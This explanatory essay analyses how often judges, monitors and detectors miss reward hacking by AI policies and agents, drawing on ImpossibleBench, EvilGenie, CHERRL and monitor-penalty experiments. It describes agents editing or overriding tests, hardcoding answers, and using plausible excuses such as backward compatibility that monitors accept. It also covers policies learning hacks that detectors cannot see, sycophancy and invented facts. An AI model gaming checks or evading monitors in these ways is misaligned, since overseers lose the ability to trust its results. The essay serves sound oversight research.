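A benchmark of ordinary failures can understate a judge's miss rate on a trained policy, because training can select for failures that the judge passes. Suppose a judge's only error is to pass every failed attempt in which the gripper blocks the camera's view of the object. If this happens in 5% of ordinary failures, the judge's miss rate on the benchmark is 5%. If a policy trains on the judge's verdicts and learns to block the view every time, the miss rate for that policy is 100%. If the policy trains on a separate reward, the miss rate depends on whether that reward also favours blocking the view and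 so shares the judge's error.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports the extreme case, in which the same model provides the reward and judges success. A policy was trained in simulation to fit a nut onto a peg, with Qwen3-VL-8B's judgment of each attempt as the only reward. In five training runs, the judged success rate rose even though the policy never completed the task. Using the same model as the success check would therefore not have revealed the failure.

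They also tested RoboReward 8B as the source of reward on four simulated tasks, including this one. Although it had ranked first on its own benchmark, the policies trained on it essentially never succeeded. The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because it learned from recordings of real robots, but it shows that a low average error may be a poor guide to performance in a new setting.

Gumbsch and colleagues propose bringing back a little information from outside the model, in the form of a few demonstrations, usually three, with the moment of success marked. A second model sees examples of the judge's mistakes on these recordings and rewrites the judge's instructions. The method keeps a new version only if it lowers the judge's error score, which counts a false success 100 times as heavily as a missed one. When the task was to put a can in its place, the judge passed 26.1% of the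 unfinished clips and all the finished ones with the original instructions. With the revised instructions, it passed none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones. These rates come from the same demonstrations that guided the revision, so they probably overstate the improvement.

Training on the revised judge is a stronger test, because the policy can exploit any remaining weakness. In simulation, policies trained this way succeeded more often than those trained on the original judge, and on one task they came close to policies trained on the true reward. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, they matched policies trained on a human-defined success criterion. The demonstrations showed only normal work in progress, so they can't rule out exploits that a stronger policy might find. Like a trusted policy, though, they need human attention only once per task.

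## How many hacks detectors miss

A detector's precision is fairly easy to measure because people only have to check the cases it flagged, but measuring its miss rate requires a complete count of hacks, including those nobody noticed. Researchers can search the unflagged cases for hacks or build a test in which they know from the start which cases are hacks.

### Two misses among 11 hacks

The comparison of judges in EvilGenie shows how uncertain a count based on human review can be. Among the 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed two of 11 hacks (18%), or two of 12 (17%) by the total that Gabor and colleagues give. With so few hacks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 2% to 52% for 11 hacks and from 2% to 48% for 12. Gabor and colleagues note that METR reported the same miss rate, 16.7%, in its evaluation of GPT-5, but METR had found only 18 hacks,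 so the match could easily be a coincidence.

The interval accounts for chance in which of the known hacks GPT-5 caught, but not for hacks missing from the count. Apart from an unstated number of spot checks, people reviewed only the 27 flagged cases, so at least 281 of the 308 programs had no systematic review. If 1% of those 281 were hacks, there would be about three more, and GPT-5 would have missed them all, because any program it flagged would have been reviewed. Its miss rate would then be five in 14, or 36%, twice the measured rate.

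Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many hacks passed every test and also got past the judges. But three would be enough, and a hack that fails the visible tests only has to get past the judges. A few spot checks wouldn't rule out three hacks. If 3 of 281 programs were hacks, a reviewer would have to read 177 programs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A larger sample narrows the interval, but the count of hacks may still be incomplete. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 paper, reports 505 confirmed hacks in 677 attempts by models that were permitted to hack. A review panel that saw only the finished submissions cleared 33 of the 505, or 6.5%, with an interval of 4.7% to 9.0%. The 505 doesn't include any hacks that went unconfirmed.

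Comparing two detectors' results can sometimes give an estimate of how many hacks both missed. Suppose one finds 60 hacks, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's hacks. If the two err independently, it also found about half of all hacks, so the estimated total is 100. But if they tend to miss the same hacks, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. With 45 hacks on both lists, the same calculation gives 67, even if the real total is 100. Language models probably share many of their misses. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, the three best models agreed on 91% of verdicts, although all three made many errors.

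### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that an after-the-fact audit has an error rate, which researchers can avoid by designing the environment to include an opportunity to hack. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, went further and removed the honest way to succeed. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the task description. In one version, it changed a single expected value, for instance from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. In the other, it kept the original test and added the contradictory one. Agents could read and edit the tests but were told to leave them alone and to stop if they found them faulty, so every pass counts as a hack.

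The tasks are 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, also the source of EvilGenie's problems, and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, served as monitors and read transcripts of the passing runs. On the contest problems, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of 193 hacks. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% of 2,371 hacks, and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The difference between the two sets of tasks is too large to be due to chance.

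One way agents got past the monitors was by appealing to backward compatibility. In one task, an agent had to make a database tool use a new setting instead of an outdated one, but the altered test passed only if the tool used the outdated value whenever both were present. The agent wrote code that gave the outdated value priority and explained that older programs might still depend on it. Opus 4 classified this as legitimate, although its instructions warned about this excuse and told it to answer "cheating" when unsure.

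Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether the agent invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. Gabor and colleagues add that many of the agents corrected a faulty test, which is arguably what a user would want. Some of the monitors' misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as a hack. The design also leaves out failed attempts, such as the hardcoded programs in EvilGenie that didn't pass even the visible tests.

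Making tasks impossible shows which runs are hacks, but not which runs are honest. To look for false alarms, Zhong and colleagues ran the monitors on passing runs from the original tasks. They read some of the flagged transcripts and found real cheating in most of them, so the share of flagged runs is only an upper bound on the false alarm rate.

The miss rate may also depend on which models the hacks come from. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their hacks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Besides editing tests, they wrote special cases for the test inputs, created objects that count as equal to anything, and wrote functions that change their answer based on how many times they have run.

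Detection also depends on what the monitor can read. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) introduced the command-line runs that Belenky and colleagues later used. It used GPT-5.4 to score three versions of the same hacks against the same 2,352 honest runs.

| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Hacks missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and commands | 96.8% | 18% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 94.7% | 38% |
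| Commands and their output only | 91.7% | 56% |

The miss rate triples from the first row to the last, but AUROC falls by only five points because it also counts thresholds with far too many false alarms for practical use.

### A planted bias and the start of hacking

ImpossibleBench tests whether a monitor recognises a finished hack. Someone testing a generated reward also wants to know whether, and when, a policy in training began to hack. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. A language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge adds a bonus for a planted feature:

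proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a friendly tone, a fixed format and self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of them on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on medical questions. Six of the eight training runs led to hacking.

Because the researchers record the clean score and the bonus separately, they can identify the step at which hacking starts. They define it as the first step where both the share of answers that earn the bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that show the shortcut reach set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 16% to 24% for the first share and 15% to 30% for the second, and used the most frequent result as the reference. The onset is sharp in some runs, such as a medical run where all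 12 combinations gave a step between 91 and 95. In the run with the format bias, the results ranged from 301 to 443.

The detectors read the finished logs, including the total reward but not the clean score. RHDA, the agent that Wang and colleagues designed, compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at various steps and narrows down its onset. The researchers also gave the logs to the coding agent Claude Code, running on four models. Two simpler monitors read three answers and the policy's written reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step by itself. In the table, a negative number means the detector placed the onset before the reference.

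| Detector | Runs flagged, of 6 | Range of errors, in steps | Average size of error, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | −6 to +82 | 20 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | −15 to +84 | 28 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | +5 to +104 | 33 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 | −15 to +136 | 45 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 | −180 to +35 | 46 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 6 | −302 to +34 | 70 |
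| Simple monitor | 3 | −146 to +53 | 72 |
| Simple monitor that also sees the reward | 3 | −188 to +74 | 100 |

Both simple monitors missed all three medical runs. In one run, the planted feature was a closing phrase such as "feel free" to ask more. This phrase is unremarkable in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads from a few answers to most of them, which a monitor that checks each step separately can't detect.

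The six detectors without a miss may be less reliable than they look. A detector that catches six hacks out of six could still have a true miss rate of up to 46%. Wang and colleagues don't report testing the detectors on the two runs without hacking, and a detector that flagged every run would also have missed nothing. They repeated many of the evaluations and averaged the dates from the repetitions that raised an alarm. Some repetitions with Claude Code raised none, so running it once may miss more hacks than the table suggests.

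A detector may also raise an alarm about something other than the planted feature. When Claude Code with Haiku placed the onset 302 steps too early, it reported that answers had grown longer, but the planted feature was self-praise. The table counts this as a detection. The estimated onset dates also don't show how soon a detector would have raised the alarm during training, because it could look back from the end of the run.

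The miss rate also depends on the definition of hacking. CHERRL's reference marks the spread of the shortcut, whether or not the answers get worse. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before this training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with a bias towards particular words and 43.2 with a bias towards a friendly tone. These two biased policies improved less than the unbiased one, but they scored no lower than the starting model, so by this measure they would not count as hacks under the base-policy definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. The simple monitors missed both, and excluding these two policies would reduce the monitors' misses from three in six to one in four.

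### Single runs and groups of runs

The contrastive benchmark of coding agents tests whether a detector does better when it can compare several runs. It contains 268 runs with hacks and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them as fictional conversations between a user and a coding agent, and three software engineers checked them. A detector reads one, five or ten runs at a time and decides which contain hacks.

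The best model, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% on single runs and 63% on groups of ten. The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but it defines the measure as a macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for honest runs. Very different miss rates can produce the same score. The table shows two possibilities for each figure, assuming the same mix of hacks and honest runs as in the full data set.

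| Macro F1 | Miss rate if there are no false alarms | Miss rate if it equals the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (single runs) | 88% | 55% |
| 63% (groups of ten) | 65% | 37% |

Tossing a coin for each run would score about 50%. GPT-5.2 may still have done better than a coin on single runs if, for instance, it rarely raised false alarms but missed most hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 clearly showed this pattern. On single runs, all its flags were correct, but it scored below 37%, which on the same assumption means it caught fewer than one in 20 of the hacks, which it had written itself. In groups of ten, its score rose by 34 points, the largest gain of any model.

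The benchmark's results by type of hack use a different measure, the match rate, which scores how well a model's description of a hack it has flagged fits the right category. Match rates were between 0.6 and 0.95 for hacks that change or target the tests. They were between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that require an understanding of the task's purpose, such as padding code with comments to make it look thorough or searching the web for the solution. These figures show that models struggle to explain the second type, but they are not miss rates, because a model can flag a run correctly and give the wrong reason.

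Detectors also gave too much weight to what the user and the agent said in the conversation. If the user accepted the work, or the agent admitted that its code was inefficient, detectors often classified the run as honest. They could similarly miss a hack by a policy trained on a flawed reward if the policy describes its shortcut as a reasonable compromise.

### Comparing miss rates between studies

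Planted hacks may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The prompt for the contrastive benchmark asked for hacks that were subtle but detectable, and an automatic filter for detectability helped choose the runs that people reviewed. Asking for subtlety probably raises the miss rate, while requiring detectability lowers it by removing hacks that nobody could find. CHERRL plants one bias at a time with a large bonus, whereas a real judge has many weaker biases that are hard to tell apart. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can only cheat or fail, which may lead to cruder hacks than a policy would learn over a long training run.

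The closest comparison is between EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench, because both use contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 caught 82% of the hacks that people confirmed in EvilGenie, and the monitors in ImpossibleBench caught 86% to 89%. These rates are similar, but the judges and their instructions differed, and EvilGenie's interval is wide enough to fit almost any result. The gap within ImpossibleBench between contest problems and large software projects is better evidence, because the design and the monitors' instructions stayed the same.

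Studies also measure detection in different units. EvilGenie, ImpossibleBench and the contrastive benchmark count single outputs or runs. CHERRL counts whole training runs, and Polynomaly counts policies, with at most 23 per task. HackBench, from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), counts individual commands within 169 hacked runs, some of which the researchers made by inserting a hacking command into the log. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the hacking commands in an average run, and 55% of the commands it flagged were actual hacks. This 31% miss rate per command can't be compared with a miss rate per run, because finding one of several hacking commands is enough to expose a run. *RH-Detect* (2026) proposes a unified benchmark for detectors, which would make comparisons easier if all studies reported results in the same unit.

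A test of a generated reward usually needs to classify policies rather than individual outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses half of all hacked outputs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. A tester runs it on 100 outputs from each policy and flags the policy if the detector flags at least seven.

| Outputs that are hacks | Outputs checked | Flags needed | Chance of flagging the policy |
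|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 7 | 0.4% |
| 3% | 100 | 7 | 6% |
| 30% | 100 | 7 | 99.8% |
| 0% | 2,000 | 55 | 1% |
| 3% | 2,000 | 55 | 96% |

The policy that hacks in 30% of its outputs produces about 16 flags per 100 outputs, compared with two for an honest policy, so the tester will almost certainly catch it even though the detector misses half of its hacks. The policy that hacks in 3% of its outputs produces between three and four flags, which is hard to distinguish from the honest policy's two. The difference becomes visible when the tester checks 2,000 outputs.

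The calculation assumes that the detector has an even chance of catching each hack, independently of the others. But a detector with a 50% miss rate could instead always catch one type of hack and never catch another. If half of the hacking policies use only the second type, the detector catches none of their hacks, and the tester misses nearly all of these policies however many outputs they check. This is realistic because training tends to make a policy repeat whichever hack earned a reward, as with the lists of train names and CHERRL's closing phrases. The Evaluator Stress Test, for example, missed most answers that flattered the user, so its average miss rate would be a poor guide to how well it detects a policy that had learned only to flatter.

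## Capable policies and policies trained against the detector

A detector's miss rate is measured on one collection of hacks, and it can rise later even if nobody changes the detector. A more capable policy may find kinds of hacks that the detector's designers never considered, even if the detector's verdicts aren't used in training or selection. Using the verdicts can also raise the miss rate. Training that penalises flagged outputs makes unflagged hacks more rewarding than flagged ones, and a reward generator that keeps only the rewards whose policies pass will also keep those whose policies hack undetected.

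A policy can learn to evade a detector without intending to deceive. Suppose a policy has two hacks, A and B, that earn one point each, and the detector flags every A but no B. At first 8% of outputs are A and 2% are B, so the detector catches 80% of the hacks. If each flag subtracts a point, A earns nothing and B still earns one, so ordinary training makes A rarer and B more common. Once A has disappeared, the detector misses every hack, even though the policy has no representation of the detector.

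### Unfamiliar hacks

Pan and colleagues found that some proxies led to hacking only in larger networks, so a detector trained on the hacks of small networks may have had no examples of those that appear in large ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* measures how well detection carries over to unfamiliar hacks, using three kinds: needlessly long answers, cheating on code tests, and sycophancy, here meaning giving up a correct answer when the user objects. A detector trained on long answers also recognised sycophancy fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 75% to 77%. When either the training hacks or the test hacks came from coding, the AUROC was only 55% to 62%.

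The hacks carried over more easily. Training a language model to exploit the reward on coding tasks also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy was not rewarded. A detector built for the coding hack would probably miss much of this side effect.

In September 2026, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors of its written reasoning. OpenAI based this warning largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitoring works.

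### A detector as a penalty

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested what happens when training penalises whatever a detector flags. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a planted loophole. The prompt gives the name of the function that runs the tests. If the model defines a function with that name, its version replaces the real tests, and a wrong program can get full marks. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and compiling earns another half point. Each set-up had ten training runs of 400 steps. A run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if correctness collapsed.

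Without a detector, all ten runs hacked. Wong and colleagues then added a 3-point penalty for each flag from one of two learned detectors. One was a probe, trained on unrelated examples of deception, that read the model's activations. The other was a language model, Qwen3 235B, that judged each answer using a general description of reward hacking. Most runs still hacked. With the judge, the trained model solved 12.7% of the test problems, only slightly more than before training and far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

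For comparison, the researchers simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. They also estimated whether hacking would earn more reward than honest attempts under the 90% version, assuming 35% of honest attempts succeed. The table extends their calculation to the other detectors, using each one's error rates before training.

| Detector | Accuracy | Hacks flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Average reward, hack | Average reward, honest attempt |
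|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Both simulated detectors did at least as well as the learned ones at suppressing hacks and preserving performance, even though the 70% version was less accurate than both learned detectors. It caught slightly more hacks than the judge, but it also penalised so much honest work that the incentive to hack was at least as strong as under the judge. Wong and colleagues conclude that the pattern of a detector's errors matters more than their number. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because they favour no particular kind of hack, but a learned detector tends to repeat its mistakes.

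The table also suggests that the penalties were too weak from the start. When the penalty equals the reward for passing, hacking earns less on average than honest attempts only if the share of hacks flagged, minus the share of honest outputs flagged, is larger than the share of honest attempts that fail. Here 65% of honest attempts failed, and neither learned detector reached that threshold, though the judge came close. Easier problems lower the threshold, and they did reduce hacking. Even without a detector, only 60% of runs hacked on the easiest set.

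A judge's accuracy before training predicted the outcome poorly. GLM 5.1, another judge, had almost the same accuracy as Qwen3 235B and flagged the same share of hacks, but the model trained with it solved 19.4% of the test problems. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in training also did 30% to 34% worse on those runs. The margins of error are wide, but leaving a second judge out of the reward evidently does not make it independent.

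A detector can also become worse at detecting hacks when no hacking occurs. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never learned the hack, so every flag was a false alarm. Training still reduced the flags to almost none. Afterwards the probe recognised only 48% of a fixed set of known hacks, down from 89% before, so the absence of flags had become weaker evidence that the policy wasn't hacking.

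Dropping flagged outputs from training, instead of penalising them, did not reliably prevent hacking. Even with the true labels, the model hacked in four of ten runs, because training still rewarded answers that replaced the tests but also solved the task. Stronger penalties prevented more hacking, but in 40% of the runs with the strongest probe penalty, the model stopped giving correct answers.

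An earlier version of the study, *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), had a more hopeful result, with no hacking in three runs where a probe supplied the penalty. But three runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 71%. The probes also differed, since the earlier one was trained on hacks from the same kind of problem. A probe trained on such hacks also prevented hacking in the later study. So did the strong penalty in Hacktrace, whose detector was trained on similar shortcuts. All these detectors needed examples of the hack, which someone testing a new reward doesn't have.

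### Better penalties on two other tasks

Wong and colleagues also trained the model to write short biographies. The reward sums scores for the number of factual claims, the share that Wikipedia supports and the quality of the writing. The flawed version doubles the weight on the number of claims, and the model hacks it by inventing facts. The researchers compared their standard detectors with improved set-ups that flagged more outputs and used easier subjects. The improved judge was also a more capable model, and the improved probe dropped flagged outputs instead of penalising them. The figures are averages over ten runs, except those for the untrained model.

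| Training | Score for number of claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 23% |
| Sound reward, no detector | 0.37 | 49% |
| Flawed reward, no detector | 0.96 | 11% |
| Flawed reward, standard judge | 0.93 | 9% |
| Flawed reward, improved judge | 0.40 | 32% |
| Flawed reward, standard probe | 0.93 | 10% |
| Flawed reward, improved probe | 0.88 | 11% |

The improved judge stopped the hack but recovered only part of the accuracy the sound reward produced. The improved probe barely helped. On a third task, medical advice, the improved judge and probe both reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The researchers knew the loophole in each task and tested only one small model, so these results may be better than a tester would get with an unknown flaw.

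### Training the detector against an adversary

One response to adaptation is to expose the detector to it in advance. Adversarial Reward Auditing does this with two models. A language model called the Hacker tries to exploit a fixed reward model, and a detector called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that each answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is the proxy reward plus log A times a coefficient, minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The log A term lowers the reward by about 0.1 times the coefficient when A = 0.9, and by about 2.3 times the coefficient when A = 0.1.

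The Auditor learns to recognize genuine answers from ones that people preferred and that also passed a separate measure of success. Its examples of hacks are the Hacker's most suspicious answers. An answer is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred answer but differs from the rejected answer in a different way than the preferred answer does. Suppose the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 5. The Hacker's answer exceeds the preferred one by 2, and dividing this by the gap of 2 between preferred and rejected gives 1. The method multiplies the result by 1 − C, where C is the cosine of the angle between the two differences in the reward model's activations. If C is 0.2, the suspicion score is 0.8.

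The Auditor keeps training as the Hacker changes, including on older hacks that it had trouble detecting. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the proxy reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's score, A. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for hacks. With a power of 2, answers with those scores keep 79% and 4% of their reward, respectively.

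The results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models in the experiments, were as follows.

| | Sycophancy | Answer length, in tokens | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary training | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Frozen Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Using the Auditor helped more than using the same hacks to repair the reward model. It also didn't hurt task performance, with 38.4% of coding problems solved, compared with 37.1% after ordinary training. But cheating on code tests was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning, so freezing the Auditor did not make it fully robust to further training of the policy.

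The paper reports miss rates of 5.2% for coding hacks and 8.6% for sycophancy, with false alarm rates of 5.6% and 6.8% respectively. These look better than its other results. The coding error rates imply an AUROC of at least 89%, but the paper reports 84% for coding elsewhere, so the two figures must come from different tests. The 84% figure may be the safer one to rely on.

The method also needs a reward model with activations. A reward program like Eureka's has no activations, so the Auditor would have to use something else, such as the policy's behaviour. An adversary could still search for exploits of the program, but the approach would need new tests in that setting.

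### Trip wires outside the reward

Another approach is to keep the detector's verdicts out of training. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with trip wires, instructions that tempt a model to take a known shortcut. One trip wire asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and gives "<<title>>" as the format. A model that returns the placeholder satisfies a simple format check without writing a title. The hack rate is the share of trip wires where the model's answer matches at least one shortcut listed for that trip wire.

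Training never uses this rate, so it can't directly reward answers that avoid the listed patterns. Guo and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when it becomes a target. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on automatic format checks alone, the hack rate rose as high as 65.7%. They also tested adding IntentCheck to the reward. This language-model judge checks whether an answer does what the user wanted, and it reduced the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

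IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, would not have revealed the reward hacking. The policy trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on it despite a high hack rate. IFEval checks formal requirements much as the training reward did, so it was open to similar shortcuts.

Trip wires cover only the shortcuts that their designers list, in this case four general types, so a low trigger rate doesn't show that a policy takes no other shortcuts. Leaving trip wires out of the reward also doesn't make them fully independent of it, as the experiment by Wong and colleagues showed for three judges that were not used in training. Trip wires may be less exposed to this problem if their fixed rules have little in common with the training judge.

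### Selection among generated rewards

Even when a detector is not part of the reward, a reward generator that uses it to choose among candidates can select for flaws the detector misses. In the earlier example where training exposed every flaw, 25% of the rewards that passed the detector were flawed. If a search ends with eight such rewards and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is flawed is 90% (1 − 0.75⁸).

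If hacks raise scores above what any policy can earn without hacking, a search that picks the highest-scoring of the eight candidate reward functions will pick a flawed one 90% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. The better the search is at finding high scores, the more its result depends on whether hacks can inflate them.

Wong and colleagues used such a score for the biographies, measuring overall performance by the reward without the double weight. The policy trained on the flawed reward without a detector scored 1.46, and the one trained with the improved judge scored 1.25. A search that chose between them by this score would have picked the first policy, which invents facts.

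One language model often writes all the candidate rewards, so their flaws may not be independent. In the extreme case, all eight share a flaw 25% of the time and none has it otherwise. The chance of a flawed winner is then only 25%, but when the winner is flawed, there is no sound candidate to replace it.

Repeated rounds of selection can make the detector miss a larger share of hacks. Suppose a generator writes 100 rewards, of which 40 lead to hack A, ten lead to hack B and 50 are sound. The detector catches every case of A and none of B, so 60 rewards pass. If hacks outscore honest work, the winner is one of the ten that lead to B. In a loop like Eureka's, the generator then revises this winner. If the revisions keep the flaw, the detector misses every hack in the next round, and its miss rate rises from 20% to 100% without any policy having trained against it.

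### Why the fitness function is no longer held out

A fitness function used to select the winner can't also serve as a held-out check on it, because selection inflates the winner's score, as in the earlier example of 400 equally good policies. The effect is large even with few candidates. Suppose each score is the sum of real quality and the function's error, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 10 points each. On average, the highest-scoring of eight candidates will score about 20 points above the mean, but only half of that lead will reflect real quality.

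New trials with the same function remove the other half only if it came from luck. If the function overrates some behaviour, new trials will repeat the mistake. For example, a running robot that exploits a distance measure will exploit it again in new trials. Detecting that kind of error requires a different measure.

### A final check used once

A common remedy is to keep one check out of training, selection and feedback to the generator, then apply it once to the winning policy. This check must differ from the earlier detector, which the winner has already passed. It can be resource-intensive because it is applied to only one policy. For example, a person could watch the winner for an hour, which would be impractical for all 400 of Eureka's candidates.

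Suppose the final check misses 20% of flawed rewards and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. When each search has eight candidates and hacks inflate their scores, 90 of 100 searches produce a flawed winner. The check accepts 18 of these and nine of the ten sound winners. It rejects most flawed winners, but two thirds of the rewards it accepts are still flawed, and 73 searches end without a reward.

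The tester may then be tempted to keep trying candidates until one passes. The table shows how often each approach ends with a flawed reward, assuming hacks always score above honest work.

| Candidates that passed the detector | Winner is flawed | Final check used once accepts a flawed reward | Check repeated until a candidate passes accepts a flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% | 5% |
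| 2 | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 8 | 90% | 18% | 34% |
| 16 | 99% | 20% | 56% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 20% | 87% |

With eight candidates, repeating the check ends with a sound reward in 66% of searches, compared with 9% when the tester stops after one try. But the risk of accepting a flawed reward keeps growing with the number of candidates, because each additional flawed one could wrongly pass. Stopping after one try accepts a flawed reward in at most 20% of searches, so it is safer when a bad reward would do serious harm.

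Changing the score used for ranking helps more than either approach. If hacks didn't affect the ranking, the winner would be flawed 25% of the time, and 7% of the winners that passed a single final check would be flawed. The final check becomes less independent if the generator revises a winning reward based on why it failed. The revised reward then needs a different final check, or the tester has to treat a pass as weaker evidence.
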